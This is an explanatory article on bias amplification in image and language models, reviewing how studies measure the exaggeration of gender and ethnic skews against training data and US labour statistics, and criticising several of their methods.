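# Bias amplification: when language and image models exaggerate real demographic skews

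## What it means for a model to exaggerate a demographic skew

Men make up about 84 per cent of engineers in the United States, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS). In *Newer Is Not Fairer*, Gupta and Brown (2026) asked four versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion for photos of engineers, and 96 to 97 per cent of the results looked like men.

A model exaggerates a demographic skew, which researchers call bias amplification, when its output leans the same way as a reference distribution, or baseline, but lies further from an even split. The skew is the distance between a group's share and an even split. Engineering, with 16 per cent women, has a skew of 34 percentage points towards men, while the engineers generated by Stable Diffusion have a skew of 46 or 47 points. If about 16 per cent of the generated engineers had been women, the output would have reflected the baseline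 without amplifying its skew.

A percentage point is the difference between two percentages. Near the ends of the scale, the same number of points can represent very different relative changes. If women's share of a job falls from 16 to 4 per cent, it drops 12 points and shrinks by three-quarters. A fall from 90 to 78 per cent is also 12 points, but the share shrinks by only about 13 per cent. If the share starts at 4 per cent, it cannot fall by more than 4 points, so a small point change can hide the near-total disappearance of women from a model's output.

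Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, write the comparison as a subtraction:

amplification = |G − 50| − |T − 50|

G is the percentage of women in the generated images, and T is the percentage in the training images, which the model learned from. The upright bars drop any minus sign, so each term is a skew, measured as the distance from 50 per cent. In the paper's opening example, women are 25 per cent of the engineers in the training images and 10 per cent of those in the generated images. The skews are therefore 25 and 40 points, an apparent amplification of 15 points. A negative result would mean that the model had reduced the skew.

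### Compared with what?

Bias amplification originally meant that a model's predictions were more skewed than its training data. In *Men Also Like Shopping* (2017), Zhao and colleagues measured how strongly each activity was associated with one gender in a model's training set. They counted the bias as amplified if an activity that already leaned towards one gender leaned further that way in the labels the model gave to new images. In *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification* (2022), Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues use a similar definition, in which a model makes certain predictions for some groups more often than expected from its training data. *Directional Bias Amplification* (Wang and Russakovsky, 2021) keeps the idea but criticizes the 2017 measure, partly because it doesn't account for how common each group is in the data.

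Gupta and Brown, by contrast, compare the engineers in model output with labour statistics, the official shares of workers by job and group. A comparison with training data shows what the model has added to the material it learned from, while this one shows whether the output misrepresents the workforce, regardless of where the error arose. If photographs of engineers on the web already contain too few women, a model can reproduce that proportion exactly and still misrepresent the profession.

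A language model is also trained on more than one dataset. It first learns from a huge body of text and then goes through post-training, the later stages that turn it into an assistant, each with its own data. *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (2026) counted male and female mentions of 15 occupations in the data for one such stage of OLMo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. Most of the occupations had more male mentions than female ones. If women mostly do one of those jobs in reality, a model that matched this text would reflect its data but contradict the labour statistics.

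The remaining baseline is the share of women that people believe a job has. These beliefs can differ from the official share, and a 2015 study of image search suggested that pictures may help form them.

A claim that a model exaggerates a skew is incomplete without a baseline, because the same pictures can exaggerate the skew relative to one baseline and not another. Suppose that women make up 30 per cent of the workers in an invented job, that they appear in 20 per cent of the training pictures, and that people guess the figure is 10 per cent. If women are 20 per cent of the workers in a model's pictures, the model exaggerates the skew in the workforce, because women are 30 points short of half in the pictures and only 20 points short in the job itself. The model matches the skew in its training data. Its skew is milder than the one people believe exists, and someone who saw enough of its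 pictures might end up with a more accurate idea of the job.

### Three jobs and five kinds of output

Now keep to labour statistics and take three invented jobs, in which women are 20, 50 and 90 per cent of the workers. The first has a skew of 30 points towards men, the second has none, and the third has a skew of 40 points towards women. In percentages of women, a model's output could look like this:

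| Kind of output | Job with 20% women | Job with 50% women | Job with 90% women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflection | 20 | 50 | 90 |
| Exaggeration | 10 | 50 | 97 |
| Uniform shift, 15 points towards men | 5 | 35 | 75 |
| Reversal | 70 | no minority to enlarge | 30 |
| Modal output | 0 | 0 or 100 | 100 |

Exaggeration moves each skewed job further towards its own majority and leaves a balanced job unchanged, because it has no majority to inflate. A uniform shift moves every job towards the same group, whatever the job's own skew. In a reversal, the baseline minority becomes the majority. For example, in *Generating the Modal Worker*, van der Linden, Kumar and colleagues (2026) asked Google's Gemini 2.5 for profiles of software developers, and 85 per cent of the profiles were of women, compared with 20 per cent of software developers in the BLS figures.

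Modal output gives nearly every generated person in a job the same attribute. The name comes from the mode, the most frequent value in a dataset. In the table, modal output follows the majority, which makes it the most extreme form of exaggeration. It can also reverse a skew, as it would if a model made every worker in the first job a woman. The effect is most visible in the balanced job, where half of the workers are left out whichever gender the model produces. Van der Linden and colleagues liken a system that makes every engineer a man to one that classifies rather than represents a population.

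The uniform shift row causes trouble in practice. Every figure in it is exactly 15 points from the labour statistics, but the skew grew only in the first job, from 30 points to 45. The second job had no skew, and the shift created one of 15 points. In the third, the skew shrank from 40 points to 25 because men were the minority and the model raised their share. Averaging the distances would give a bias of 15 points, which would not show whether the model exaggerates.

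Gupta and Brown define their "amplification gap" as the percentage of women in the output minus the percentage in the BLS figures, so it measures only how far apart the two are. One of the largest gaps they report, 61 points, is for hair stylists in Stable Diffusion XL, where women make up 92 per cent of the workforce but 31 per cent of the images. The images grossly misrepresent the occupation, but it is hard to call this amplification, because a skew of 42 points from an even split towards women has become one of 19 points towards men.

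Subtracting one skew from the other is safer, but it can make a reversal look like amplification. Women are 74 per cent of teachers in the BLS figures that Gupta and Brown use, but 17 per cent of the teachers that Stable Diffusion 2.1 produced. The skew changes from 24 points towards women to 33 points towards men, so the formula gives 9 points of amplification, even though the images contradict the stereotype of the female teacher. Seshadri and colleagues exclude jobs whose skew changes direction, which keeps reversals from distorting the average but also leaves them out of the results.

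The result for engineers is also weaker evidence than it looked. The skew did grow, so it is fair to call that one case amplification. But women's share fell from 16 per cent to 3 or 4, which we would expect whether the model exaggerates every job's skew or shifts every job towards men. Other jobs can distinguish the two, because exaggeration would leave an evenly split job unchanged and add women to a job held mostly by women. Van der Linden and colleagues therefore fit a regression across 41 occupations, which estimates the shift and the exaggeration separately.

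### What the labour statistics count

The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) shares come from a survey of about 60,000 households, which the Census Bureau conducts for the BLS. They cover employed people aged 16 and over in the United States. The BLS's annual tables, which open with *Employment status of the civilian noninstitutional population, 1955 to date*, give the number of people employed in each detailed occupation and the percentages who are women, White, Black or African American, Asian, and Hispanic or Latino. In 2025 women were 3.5 per cent of electricians and 89.6 per cent of receptionists and information clerks. The tables give no percentages for very small occupations, such as telemarketing, with 26,000 workers.

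A few features of these figures matter for anyone who compares them with a model's output. Hispanic people may be of any race, as the Bureau of Labor Statistics notes, so the percentages for a job can add up to more than 100. The 2025 averages leave out October, when a government shutdown stopped the survey, and are not strictly comparable with earlier years. (Gupta and Brown and van der Linden and colleagues both use the figures for 2023.)

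A worse problem is that the job names in prompts often don't match the official categories well. "Scientist" covers physicists, about 20 per cent of whom are women, and psychologists, about 75 per cent of whom are. For "cleaner", Gupta and Brown had to choose between janitors, who are roughly 29 per cent women, and maids and housekeeping cleaners, who are roughly 89 per cent women. They used a weighted average of 46 per cent. Their models produced 8 to 20 per cent women, which, as they correctly point out, is too few by any of these figures. But the kind of error depends on which figure is used, because the images exaggerate the male majority among janitors and reverse the female majority among maids and housekeeping cleaners.

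### Vague requests and apparent gender

Audits of this sort nearly always use an underspecified prompt, which names a job but not the person's gender or race, such as "a photo of a judge". The model has to fill in those details, and repeating the prompt many times shows how it tends to do so. A prompt for a female judge would test only whether the model follows instructions. Seshadri and colleagues generated 500 images for each job and each wording. Repetition is necessary because a skew can exist only across a set of images, so a single picture of a male engineer can't show exaggeration.

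When a prompt is vague, the model may fill in more than the gender. Asked for a president, Stable Diffusion tended to produce a head of state, while many captions in its training data are about presidents of companies and associations. The people in the generated images then differ from those in the training data for reasons that have little to do with how the model treats gender.

Generated people also have no gender of their own to report, so for images researchers record apparent gender, the gender that a human or a classifier reads from the output. Gupta and Brown used DeepFace, a program that labels faces. One of them checked 50 images by eye and agreed with the program on 48, though they concede that this is a small check by a single reviewer. Seshadri and colleagues used a different classifier and discarded every image whose label had a probability below 0.9, which removes doubtful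 cases but also people whose appearance is ambiguous. Gender can be easier to record in text. Van der Linden and colleagues had the models fill in a gender field in each profile, so nobody had to guess from a face. All three studies count only men and women, and the BLS tables have no non-binary category for comparison.

### The factual question and the moral one

Do models exaggerate the skews in their baselines, and if so, why? A model learns by fitting its training data, so one would naively expect it to reflect the skews in that data rather than exaggerate them. Seshadri and colleagues call the reports of amplification a paradox for this reason.

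People can disagree about whether a model's output is morally wrong only when it exaggerates a skew, or also when it accurately reflects an unequal world. Measuring amplification is attractive partly because it seems to avoid this dispute. *Fairness and Bias Mitigation in Computer Vision* (2024), a survey of the field, notes that the concept does not assume groups ought to appear equally often. Removing amplification therefore reduces a model's biases only to the level already in the training set, as the survey also points out. Seshadri and colleagues remark in a footnote that even preserving a bias may be undesirable, and van der Linden and colleagues treat the BLS figures as a description of the workforce, not as an ideal. A generator that made 16 of every 100 engineers women would show no amplification against the labour statistics, but someone who thinks the 16 per cent itself results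 from unfair treatment could still object to it.

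## Recognising activities in photographs, 2017

*Men Also Like Shopping*, by Zhao and colleagues, made bias amplification widely known, and *Fairness and Bias Mitigation in Computer Vision* credits it with the first use of the term. Zhao and colleagues trained models to label photographs of everyday activities such as cooking, shopping and driving. They then ran the models on new photographs and compared the shares of men and women in the labels with those in the training set.

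The researchers used two collections of photographs from the web. In one, imSitu, each photograph comes with a table that lists a verb for the activity, such as cooking, and entries for the roles around it, such as the agent who cooks and the tool the agent holds. A model has to fill in the whole table from the photograph alone. The researchers took gender from the agent entry. After dropping verbs that rarely involve people, such as wagging, they had 212 verbs and roughly 60,000 photographs.

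The other collection, MS-COCO (COCO), is a standard test of object recognition. Here the model predicts which of 66 objects appear in a photograph and whether the person in it is a man or a woman. COCO doesn't record gender, so the researchers took it from the five captions people wrote for each photograph. They discarded any photograph whose captions mentioned both a man and a woman.

Both collections were skewed towards men before any model was trained on them. In imSitu, 64.6 per cent of the verbs had more male than female agents, and in COCO, 86.6 per cent of the objects appeared more often with men than with women. Women were more often shown shopping, washing and microwaving, while men were far more often shown driving, shooting and coaching.

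### Why the models predict gender and activity together

Both models are conditional random fields, which score whole combinations of labels rather than each label separately. For an imSitu photograph, the model computes a score for each verb and another for each pairing of a verb with a filled role, such as cooking with a woman as the agent. It outputs the combination with the highest total score.

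Researchers use this design because one label helps predict another. A blurred object in someone's hand is quite likely to be a spatula if the person is cooking. The model handles the cook's gender in the same way. If most of the cooks in the training set are women, the pairing of "cooking" and "woman" has an advantage, which matters most when the person is hard to see in the photograph. Always choosing the most likely answer can then enlarge the majority. *Feature-Wise Bias Amplification* (2018) showed that even an ideal classifier may do this, giving nearly every case the same label when the cases are hard to tell apart.

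### The bias score

For a verb or object o and a gender g, the bias score is that gender's share of the labels:

b(o, g) = c(o, g) / [c(o, man) + c(o, woman)]

Here c(o, g) is the number of times that o and g occur together. The researchers computed the score once from the training labels, which gives b\*, and once from the model's labels on new photographs, which gives b̃. They then averaged the differences:

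mean amplification = (1 / |O|) × Σ [b̃(o, g) − b\*(o, g)]

The sum covers each verb or object paired with its majority gender in training, the one for which b\*(o, g) is above one half. |O| is the number of verbs or objects. A positive result means the training majorities grew on average.

Cooking is the paper's main example. Men are 33 per cent of the agents in the training photographs of cooking and 16 per cent in the model's predictions. The score for women rises from about 0.67 to 0.84, which adds about 0.17 to the sum. The skew towards women doubles, from about 17 percentage points above an even split to 34.

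The paper's abstract states the same result in a way that is easy to misread. It describes cooking as "over 33%" more likely to involve women than men in the training set, and puts the disparity at 68 per cent after training. Both figures are percentage-point gaps between women's and men's shares of the cooks, which were 67 and 33 per cent in the training set and 84 and 16 per cent after training. Neither figure is the percentage of cooks who are women, and the first is not a relative difference, because women cook twice as often as men in the training set, or 100 per cent more often.

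This formula measures the change in the original majority's share, so a reversal can't register as amplification, as it can with the subtraction of skews that Seshadri and colleagues use. If women's share of an activity fell from 60 to 30 per cent, the formula would give −0.30, and the reversal would count as a large reduction in bias.

### How much the skews grew

On the development set, used to check a model before the final test, the majority's share rose by an average of 5.0 percentage points for imSitu verbs and 3.6 for COCO objects (mean amplification of 0.050 and 0.036, though a table in the same paper gives 0.032 for the objects). The increase for cooking was much larger, at 17 points.

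The increase was larger where the skew was already large. The mean increase was 0.072 among verbs with a training majority above 70 per cent, and 0.081 among such objects. Men were 87.8 per cent of the agents for "tuning" in training and 100 per cent in the predictions. But the predictions could also be much more skewed for a fairly balanced verb. Men were 40.2 per cent of the agents for "serving" in training and only 12.2 per cent in the predictions.

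Amplification also varied considerably around the averages. Only 45.75 per cent of the verbs showed any amplification, compared with 65.67 per cent of the objects, so the typical imSitu verb did not become more skewed. Figures for single verbs are also rough, because the full development set has 25,200 photographs for 504 verbs, or 50 per verb, so one photograph changes a verb's gender share by about two percentage points. The results support an average tendency to exaggerate, but they are much weaker evidence about any particular activity.

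### Correcting the predictions

Zhao and colleagues also proposed a correction called Reducing Bias Amplification. It changes how the model's scores become labels, without changing the trained model.

The correction first requires that, for each verb, men's share in the predictions stay within five percentage points of their share in the training data. Men are 33 per cent of the cooks in the training data, so they should be between 28 and 38 per cent of the cooks in the predictions. The researchers call this a corpus-level constraint because it applies to the whole collection rather than to any single photograph.

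That makes the problem hard to solve directly, since the best label for one photograph now depends on the labels of all the others. The researchers therefore use Lagrangian relaxation, a standard technique that replaces a strict limit with an adjustable penalty. The penalties start at zero, so the model first labels each photograph as usual. If it has labelled too many of the cooks as women, the program adds a penalty to the pairing of "cooking" and "woman", which lowers the score of that pairing in every photograph. The model then labels everything again and the program adjusts the penalties. These steps repeat until the predictions meet all the limits or 100 rounds have passed. Because the penalty is the same for every photograph, the first labels to change are those that scored only slightly higher than the alternatives.

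On the test photographs, the correction removed a little under half of the amplification and hardly affected accuracy:

| Test set | Mean amplification before | After | Reduction | Accuracy before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| imSitu verbs | 0.042 | 0.025 | 40.5% | 24.14% | 24.01% |
| COCO objects | 0.040 | 0.021 | 47.5% | 45.40% | 45.38% |

The accuracy columns use each task's standard measure, so accuracy cannot be compared between the two rows. Many verbs and objects were still outside their limits, although the number of violations fell from 149 to 102 for imSitu and from 38 to 16 for COCO. For cooking, the men's share rose only from 16 to 20 per cent.

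The correction aims for the gender ratio in the training data, not an even split. Even if it had worked perfectly, two-thirds of the predicted cooks would still have been women, as in the training photographs. It also controls only totals, so a model can predict the right number of male cooks while mislabelling the gender of many individuals. The flat accuracy figures suggest that the correction did little to make the labels more correct.

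### Captions that misgender women

In *Women also Snowboard*, Burns, Hendricks and colleagues (2018) studied errors about individuals in image captioning, in which a model writes a sentence about a photograph. They trained a captioning model on COCO photographs, about three-quarters of which showed men. The model described 34.1 per cent of the women as men, but only 4.2 per cent of the men as women. Heat maps of the image regions that most influenced the word "man" or "woman" often highlighted areas away from the person. In one photograph, the model apparently based its wrong answer on a laptop.

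Some pairings were also more common in the model's captions than in those people wrote. Of the human captions that mention a person and a motorcycle, 40 per cent use a male word, compared with 81 per cent of the model's. This differs slightly from amplification in the 2017 sense, because the total includes captions with neutral words such as "person". The male share can rise because the model writes "man" where people wrote "woman" or where they wrote "person".

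The researchers objected that the 2017 correction needs the whole test set at once, whereas a captioning program may receive one photograph at a time. The correction also relies on new photographs having the same gender ratio as the training set. Their alternative, Equalizer, changes how the model is trained. It uses copies of the photographs with the person blanked out, and penalizes the model for assigning unequal probabilities to "man" and "woman" in them. When the person is visible, it penalizes the model for giving the two words similar probabilities. Equalizer reduced the share of women whom the model called men to 13.0 per cent, while the error rate for men barely changed, at 4.6 per cent.

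Some of that improvement came from the new model writing "person" or another neutral word more often, which also lowered the share of men correctly described as men from 75 to 59 per cent. For women, the error rate fell and the share correctly described rose from 46 to 57 per cent. The new model also made fewer errors on a test set with equal numbers of men and women, where its overall error rate was 8.1 per cent, compared with 19.3 per cent for the original model.

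Burns and colleagues also tried the simpler remedy of showing the original model as many women as men during training. This made almost no difference, and the model still described 33.8 per cent of the women as men. They suggest that equal totals are not enough if women and men still appear with different objects.

### Balancing the training set

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2018), in *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough*, went further by removing photographs until each activity in imSitu appeared equally often with women and men, as did each object in COCO, as nearly as possible. If models only exaggerate the skews in their labels, models trained on this balanced data should have no gender skew to exaggerate.

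The 2017 score can only be calculated for models that predict gender, and most recognition systems don't. The researchers therefore measured what they call leakage. They trained a second program to predict the person's gender from only the list of objects in the photograph. With COCO's original labels, it was right 67.7 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance, so the objects in a photograph are correlated with the person's gender. They then repeated the test with the recognition model's output. If gender is easier to predict from the output than from the true labels, the model has strengthened the link between gender and objects.

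Because a model also makes ordinary mistakes, the researchers first added random errors to the true labels until they were only as accurate as the model. Before balancing, the program predicted gender correctly 70.5 per cent of the time from the COCO model's output and 60.5 per cent of the time from the equally inaccurate labels, a difference of 9.9 points. After balancing, the labels revealed very little about gender, but the models' output still revealed it. The COCO figures were 63.2 and 52.9 per cent, a difference of 10.4 points, and the difference for imSitu rose from 20.5 points to 21.6.

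Wang and colleagues' explanation is that researchers can balance a dataset only for features that have been labelled. Suppose a collection has equal numbers of men and women cooking, and children often appear in the cooking photographs. A model may learn to treat a child as a sign of cooking. If children appear more often with women across the whole collection, the model will then predict cooking in too many photographs of women. Balancing the collection for children as well would still leave other unlabelled features that could cause the same problem.

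Balancing clearly failed to remove gender from the model's output, but it is less certain how much of the 10 or 20 points is amplification. Balancing COCO cut the training set from 22,826 photographs to 6,156 and made the model considerably less accurate. The comparison was also uneven, because the program received the model's raw scores, which record how strongly it predicted each object, but only yes-or-no labels for the baseline. Raw scores carry more information than labels, so they could reveal more about gender even if the model's final answers exaggerated nothing.

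Measured this way, the 2017 correction had no benefit. On COCO the difference was 12.9 points without it and 13.2 points with it, as expected from a method that adjusts the counts but not the model's internal use of gender. The researchers had more success with adversarial training, in which the recognition model is also trained to prevent a second network from predicting gender from the recognition model's internal features. This cut the difference from 9.9 to 4.6 points on COCO and from 20.5 to 6.6 on imSitu, while accuracy fell by one or two points.

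### Which label is wrong?

A model can overpredict men with keyboards in two ways. It may wrongly predict a keyboard in a photo of a man, or wrongly identify a person at a keyboard as a man. The 2017 score counts only the predicted pairs, so it can't distinguish the two errors. Wang and Russakovsky made this objection in 2021 and tested it on the COCO predictions that Zhao and colleagues had released.

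Men are 70 per cent of the people with keyboards in the training data and 83 per cent in the model's predictions. The researchers found that the model reported too few keyboards in photographs of men. But among photographs that contained a keyboard, it labelled 78 per cent as showing men, when the true figure was 70 per cent. The model's mistake was in recognising gender, so a better keyboard detector would not have fixed it.

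Their replacement score measures each direction separately. It also moves the neutral point from an even split between men and women to each gender's share of the people in the collection. Men are 56 per cent of the people with ovens, so the 2017 formula treats ovens as leaning towards men. But men are about 71 per cent of the people in the collection, so women appear with ovens more often than expected. When the model lowered men's share of the people with ovens by 10 points, the 2017 formula recorded a reduction in bias, although the model had strengthened the link between ovens and women.

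Using the collection's own average as the neutral point shows which objects a model associates with a gender, while using an even split shows which gender is scarce in the output. Measured from an even split, the change for ovens is a slight reversal, from 56 per cent men to 46 per cent.

The most damaging result for the 2017 study came from a small adjustment to the COCO model, which had labelled 75.6 per cent of the test photographs as showing men when the true share was 71.2 per cent. Wang and Russakovsky moved the model's cut-off for the label "man" until the overall share was right. This reduced mean amplification from 0.040 to 0.001, while Zhao and colleagues' correction reduced it to 0.021.

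Much of the reported amplification on COCO therefore looks like a uniform shift towards men. Nearly seven in eight objects already lean towards men, so a model that adds men everywhere will appear to exaggerate the skew. By a rough calculation, raising the men's share by 4.4 points for every object would produce 3.2 of the 4.0 points of measured amplification. Some objects, including keyboards, moved further than 4.4 points, but the movements almost cancelled out after adjusting for the uniform shift.

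A uniform shift towards men is a less plausible explanation for the imSitu result. Only 64.6 per cent of its verbs lean towards men, so the shift would have to be about 17 points to produce the average amplification of 0.050. And cooking and serving moved towards women, the opposite of what such a shift would cause. The imSitu half of the 2017 study is therefore better evidence than the other half that a model exaggerated skews in both directions.

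Wang and Russakovsky also warn that two training runs that differ only in their random starting point can be equally accurate but differ greatly in amplification. They recommend repeating the training and reporting a range, which the 2017 paper does not give for its averages.

### Newer recognition models

The distinction between the two directions also appears in later work on captions. Nair, Tokas and Kerner (2025), in *A Woman with a Knife or A Knife with a Woman?*, compared 13 captioning models with the human captions in COCO. For each direction, they hid either the gender words or the object words in a caption and tested how well a program could recover the missing information from the rest. All 13 models showed less bias than the human captions in the objects they mentioned for a given gender. Eight showed more bias in the gender they chose for a given object, the same kind of error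 as with the keyboards. Three of the 13 were not trained on COCO's captions, so their scores don't measure amplification. Of the other ten, eight amplified the bias in this direction.

Nair and colleagues also found that Equalizer slightly lowered the bias from objects to gender but raised the bias from gender to objects. The first fell from 27.4 to 25.5, on a scale where 0 matches the human captions and 100 is the maximum. The second rose from −43.7 in the original model, which was far less biased than the human captions, to −8.9, which removed most of that advantage. Wang and Russakovsky had already noticed captions in which Equalizer correctly identified a woman but added wrong details that fit a stereotype of women.

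Current systems learn from far larger collections, which makes the original comparison with training data difficult. Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, used automatic classifiers to label the apparent gender of about 200 million people in one such collection of web images. They report that a straight-line fit on how often each gender occurs with a term in the data predicts 60 to 70 per cent of the gender bias in Stable Diffusion and in CLIP, a model that matches images with text. This links much of the bias to the data but doesn't show whether the models exaggerate it, because a line can fit equally well whether the model's skew equals that of the data or is twice as large.

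For captions, at least, the gap in error rates between women and men has nearly closed in some recent models. Xiang, Nakashima and Garcia (2026), in *Gender Bias in Vision-Language In-Context Learning*, used COCO photographs to test six models that take both images and text. The largest gap was 1.7 percentage points, compared with the 30 that Burns and colleagues found in 2018. The newer test was easier because it used only photographs of one person with an unambiguous gender label. Both studies accept neutral words, so a model that always wrote "person" would have no gap.

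The gap reappeared when the models were given a photograph of someone at work and a phrase such as "the doctor and", and had to favour either "his" or "her" as the next word. MiniCPM-o 2.6's error rate was 27.5 points higher for women than for men, while Phi-3.5-vision's was 13.0 points higher for men. On the COCO captions, each model's error rates for men and women had been within a tenth of a point of each other. The pronoun results can't show amplification because there is no training baseline to compare them with, but they show that a model with almost no gap in its captions can have a large one when it has to choose a pronoun.

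## Language models choosing who does which job, 2021 to 2023

Two early studies compared language models with US labour statistics and reached nearly opposite conclusions. *Bias Out-of-the-Box* (Kirk, Jun and colleagues, 2021) found that GPT-2, a text generator from OpenAI, roughly reproduced the gender split of most jobs and was often less skewed than the workforce. *Gender bias and stereotypes in Large Language Models* (Kotek, Dockum and Sun, 2023) concluded that four newer chat models exaggerated the skew. The studies used different tests as well as different models. Kirk and colleagues had GPT-2 complete the same sentences thousands of times and counted the jobs it named, while Kotek and colleagues made their models choose between two workers.

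### Thousands of completions from GPT-2

Kirk and colleagues gave GPT-2 the opening "The woman works as a" or "The man works as a" and collected 7,000 completions of each. They then added an ethnicity, religion, sexuality or political affiliation, as in "The Black woman works as a", and collected 7,000 completions for each description. Another 200,000 completions began with a first name popular in one of five world regions. A program extracted the job titles from all 396,000 completions. The researchers chose the smallest version of GPT-2, on its default settings, although newer models existed in 2021, because it was the most downloaded text generator on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models.

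Labour statistics record the share of women in each job, so the researchers calculated the same share from GPT-2's completions. They compared how often the model gave each job to women and to men, then weighted the results to match a workforce that was 47 per cent women in 2019. They found an official category for 44 of GPT-2's 50 most frequent job titles.

The researchers decided how many sentences were about women, so GPT-2 never chose anyone's gender, unlike the models that wrote worker profiles for van der Linden and colleagues. Because the overall ratio was fixed in advance, the study could detect exaggeration but not a shift of every job towards the same gender.

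The study found that GPT-2 mostly reduced the gender skew in jobs. Where women are less than a quarter of the workers, their share in GPT-2's output was on average 8.7 percentage points higher than in the statistics. Where they are more than three-quarters, it was 6.5 points lower. GPT-2 did exaggerate the skew in some jobs, such as by producing too few female bus drivers and too many female social workers.

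The order of the jobs was also similar in GPT-2's output and in the statistics. Kirk and colleagues measured this with Kendall's tau, which compares how two lists order every possible pair of jobs. It is 1 if every pair is in the same order in both lists and −1 if every pair is reversed. The result was 0.63, which means that about four pairs in five were in the same order.

Imprecision may explain some of the movement towards an even split. Where women's share of a job is close to zero, a model has far more room to overestimate it than to underestimate it, so errors tend to reduce the skew, whatever their cause. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with a general tendency to exaggerate real skews.

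### Too many waitresses

GPT-2 did exaggerate how concentrated women are in a few jobs. Eight jobs made up half of the completions about women, compared with 16 for men. The five most common jobs in the completions about women accounted for 41 per cent of them, while the top five in the labour statistics employ 17 per cent of working women. For men, the figures were 24 and 14 per cent. (The paper's text gives 10 per cent instead of 14, but the five shares in its table add up to 14.) GPT-2 described 11 per cent of women as nurses, while about 4 per cent of working women in the United States are nurses.

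A model can get the gender split of a job right and still put far too many women in it. In a group of 100 women and 100 men, for example, four women and one man might be nurses. A model that made 12 of the women and three of the men nurses would have the correct split, 80 per cent women, but three times too many nurses. Comparisons with labour statistics usually take a list of jobs and measure the gender split within each, so they cannot detect this distortion.

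The concentration was similar for every ethnic group:

| Group | GPT-2's most common job | Share in top five jobs, GPT-2 | Share in top five jobs, US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian women | Waitress (14%) | 42% | 18% |
| Black women | Waitress (18%) | 44% | 21% |
| Hispanic women | Waitress (16%) | 48% | 18% |
| White women | Waitress (17%) | 44% | 18% |
| Asian men | Waiter (9%) | 27% | 21% |
| Black men | Security guard (8%) | 29% | 18% |
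| Hispanic men | Security guard (9%) | 33% | 19% |
| White men | Waiter (6%) | 25% | 15% |

The US figures for these groups are estimates. The official tables did not break down each job by gender and ethnicity together, so the researchers assumed that women's share of a job was the same in every ethnic group.

Gender mattered more than ethnicity. Kirk and colleagues ran a regression for each of 55 jobs to separate the effect of being a woman, the effect of each ethnicity and any additional effect of combining the two. Gender made a statistically significant difference in 71 per cent of the jobs. The additional effect was significant in 38 per cent of the jobs for Hispanic women and 36 per cent for Black women, but only 16 per cent for White women. These additional effects explained only about 0.4 percentage points of the overall variation, compared with 3.2 for gender alone.

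Small average effects can hide offensive results. Prostitute was GPT-2's fourth most common job for Black women, at 5 per cent of completions, and was not in the top five for any other group. The US labour statistics have no category for prostitution, so there is no baseline. GPT-2's top five jobs for Asian men did not include software developer, which is their most common job in the US data, at 11 per cent.

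The wording of the prompt may have contributed to these results. GPT-2 gave 4 per cent of Buddhist men the job of monk. By the researchers' rough estimate, that share would require more than 70 monks at every Buddhist centre in the United States. But writers seldom mention a man's religion unless it is relevant, so a text that begins "The Buddhist man" is more likely than most to be about a monk. Prompts with only a first name produced jobs much closer to those for a man or woman with no other details given.

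### Who was late for the shift?

Kotek and colleagues tested four publicly available chat models from early 2023, which they do not name. For example, they gave the models the sentence "the doctor phoned the nurse because she was late for the morning shift" and asked who was late. "She" could refer to either person, so the correct answer is that the sentence is ambiguous.

Each sentence came in four versions, with the two jobs in either order and with "she" or "he", so the researchers could rule out other reasons for an answer. A model that chose the nurse because doctors are more likely to check up on nurses would choose the nurse for both pronouns. A model that always chose the person mentioned first would change its answer when the jobs swapped places. Only a model that relied on gender would change its answer when the pronoun alone changed.

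The researchers wrote 15 such sentences rather than use WinoBias, the standard test of this kind. WinoBias has 3,160 sentences that pair a pronoun with two stereotyped jobs, and it has been public since 2018, so newer models were probably trained on it. The researchers gave each model four versions of each sentence, three times each, for a total of 180 questions.

The models pointed out the ambiguity only 5 per cent of the time. Otherwise they mostly followed the stereotype. They were 6.8 times more likely to choose a stereotypically female job when the pronoun was "she", and 3.4 times more likely to choose a stereotypically male job when it was "he". The paper doesn't specify what these ratios compare. If they compare the two jobs in the same sentence, the models chose the stereotyped job in about 87 per cent of answers that picked one of the two for "she", and 77 per cent for "he".

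The models could avoid relying on the stereotype when the sentence included names. In sentences such as "Mary, the doctor, phoned John, the nurse", they matched the pronoun to the right name 97 to 99 per cent of the time, even though half of these sentences contradicted the stereotype.

### Did the models exceed the statistics?

Kotek and colleagues also claim that the models amplify bias beyond both the labour statistics and people's beliefs. They took the beliefs from an earlier survey in which people rated how male or female each job seemed on a scale from 1 to 7.

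Measured by Kendall's tau, the models' choices for "he" correlated at 0.67 with the ratings and 0.50 with the labour statistics. For "she", the correlations were 0.49 and 0.46. The models therefore seem to follow people's beliefs more closely than the labour statistics, although the difference for "she" is tiny. But Kendall's tau compares only the order of the jobs, so a model that doubled every skew would score the same as one that matched every share exactly, if the order stayed the same.

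The claim of amplification therefore rests on plots in which a diagonal line marks where each job would be if the models chose it as often as its rating or official share implies. For "she", the models tended to choose typically male jobs less often than the line implies and typically female jobs more often. The researchers saw no such pattern for "he", so even by their own reading the claim holds only for women. They give no figure for the size of the effect.

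A more serious problem is that the line is the wrong baseline for a choice between two jobs. Suppose that women are 90 per cent of nurses and 40 per cent of doctors. For both jobs to be on the line, the models would have to choose the nurse in 90 per cent of the sentences with "she" and the doctor in 40 per cent, which adds up to 130. A reader who knew the true shares, and thought the doctor and the nurse equally likely to be late, would calculate:

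P(nurse | she) = 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.4) ≈ 0.69

This leaves 31 per cent for the doctor, 9 points below the line. If women were 80 per cent of one job and 5 per cent of the other, the same calculation would give the first job 94 per cent, 14 points above the line. An accurate reader could therefore produce both deviations that Kotek and colleagues interpret as amplification.

Comparing the choices with people's beliefs is harder still, because a rating of 6 out of 7 can't be converted into the percentage of workers someone thinks are women. Each job also appears in only one sentence, so its position in the plots for a given pronoun is based on just 24 answers (two word orders × four models × three repetitions). The models gave the same answer in all three repetitions 90 per cent of the time, so those 24 answers amount to only about eight separate choices.

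The study is strong evidence that the models used gender stereotypes to interpret ambiguous sentences. It doesn't establish that they exaggerated either the statistics or people's beliefs.

### What the explanations left out

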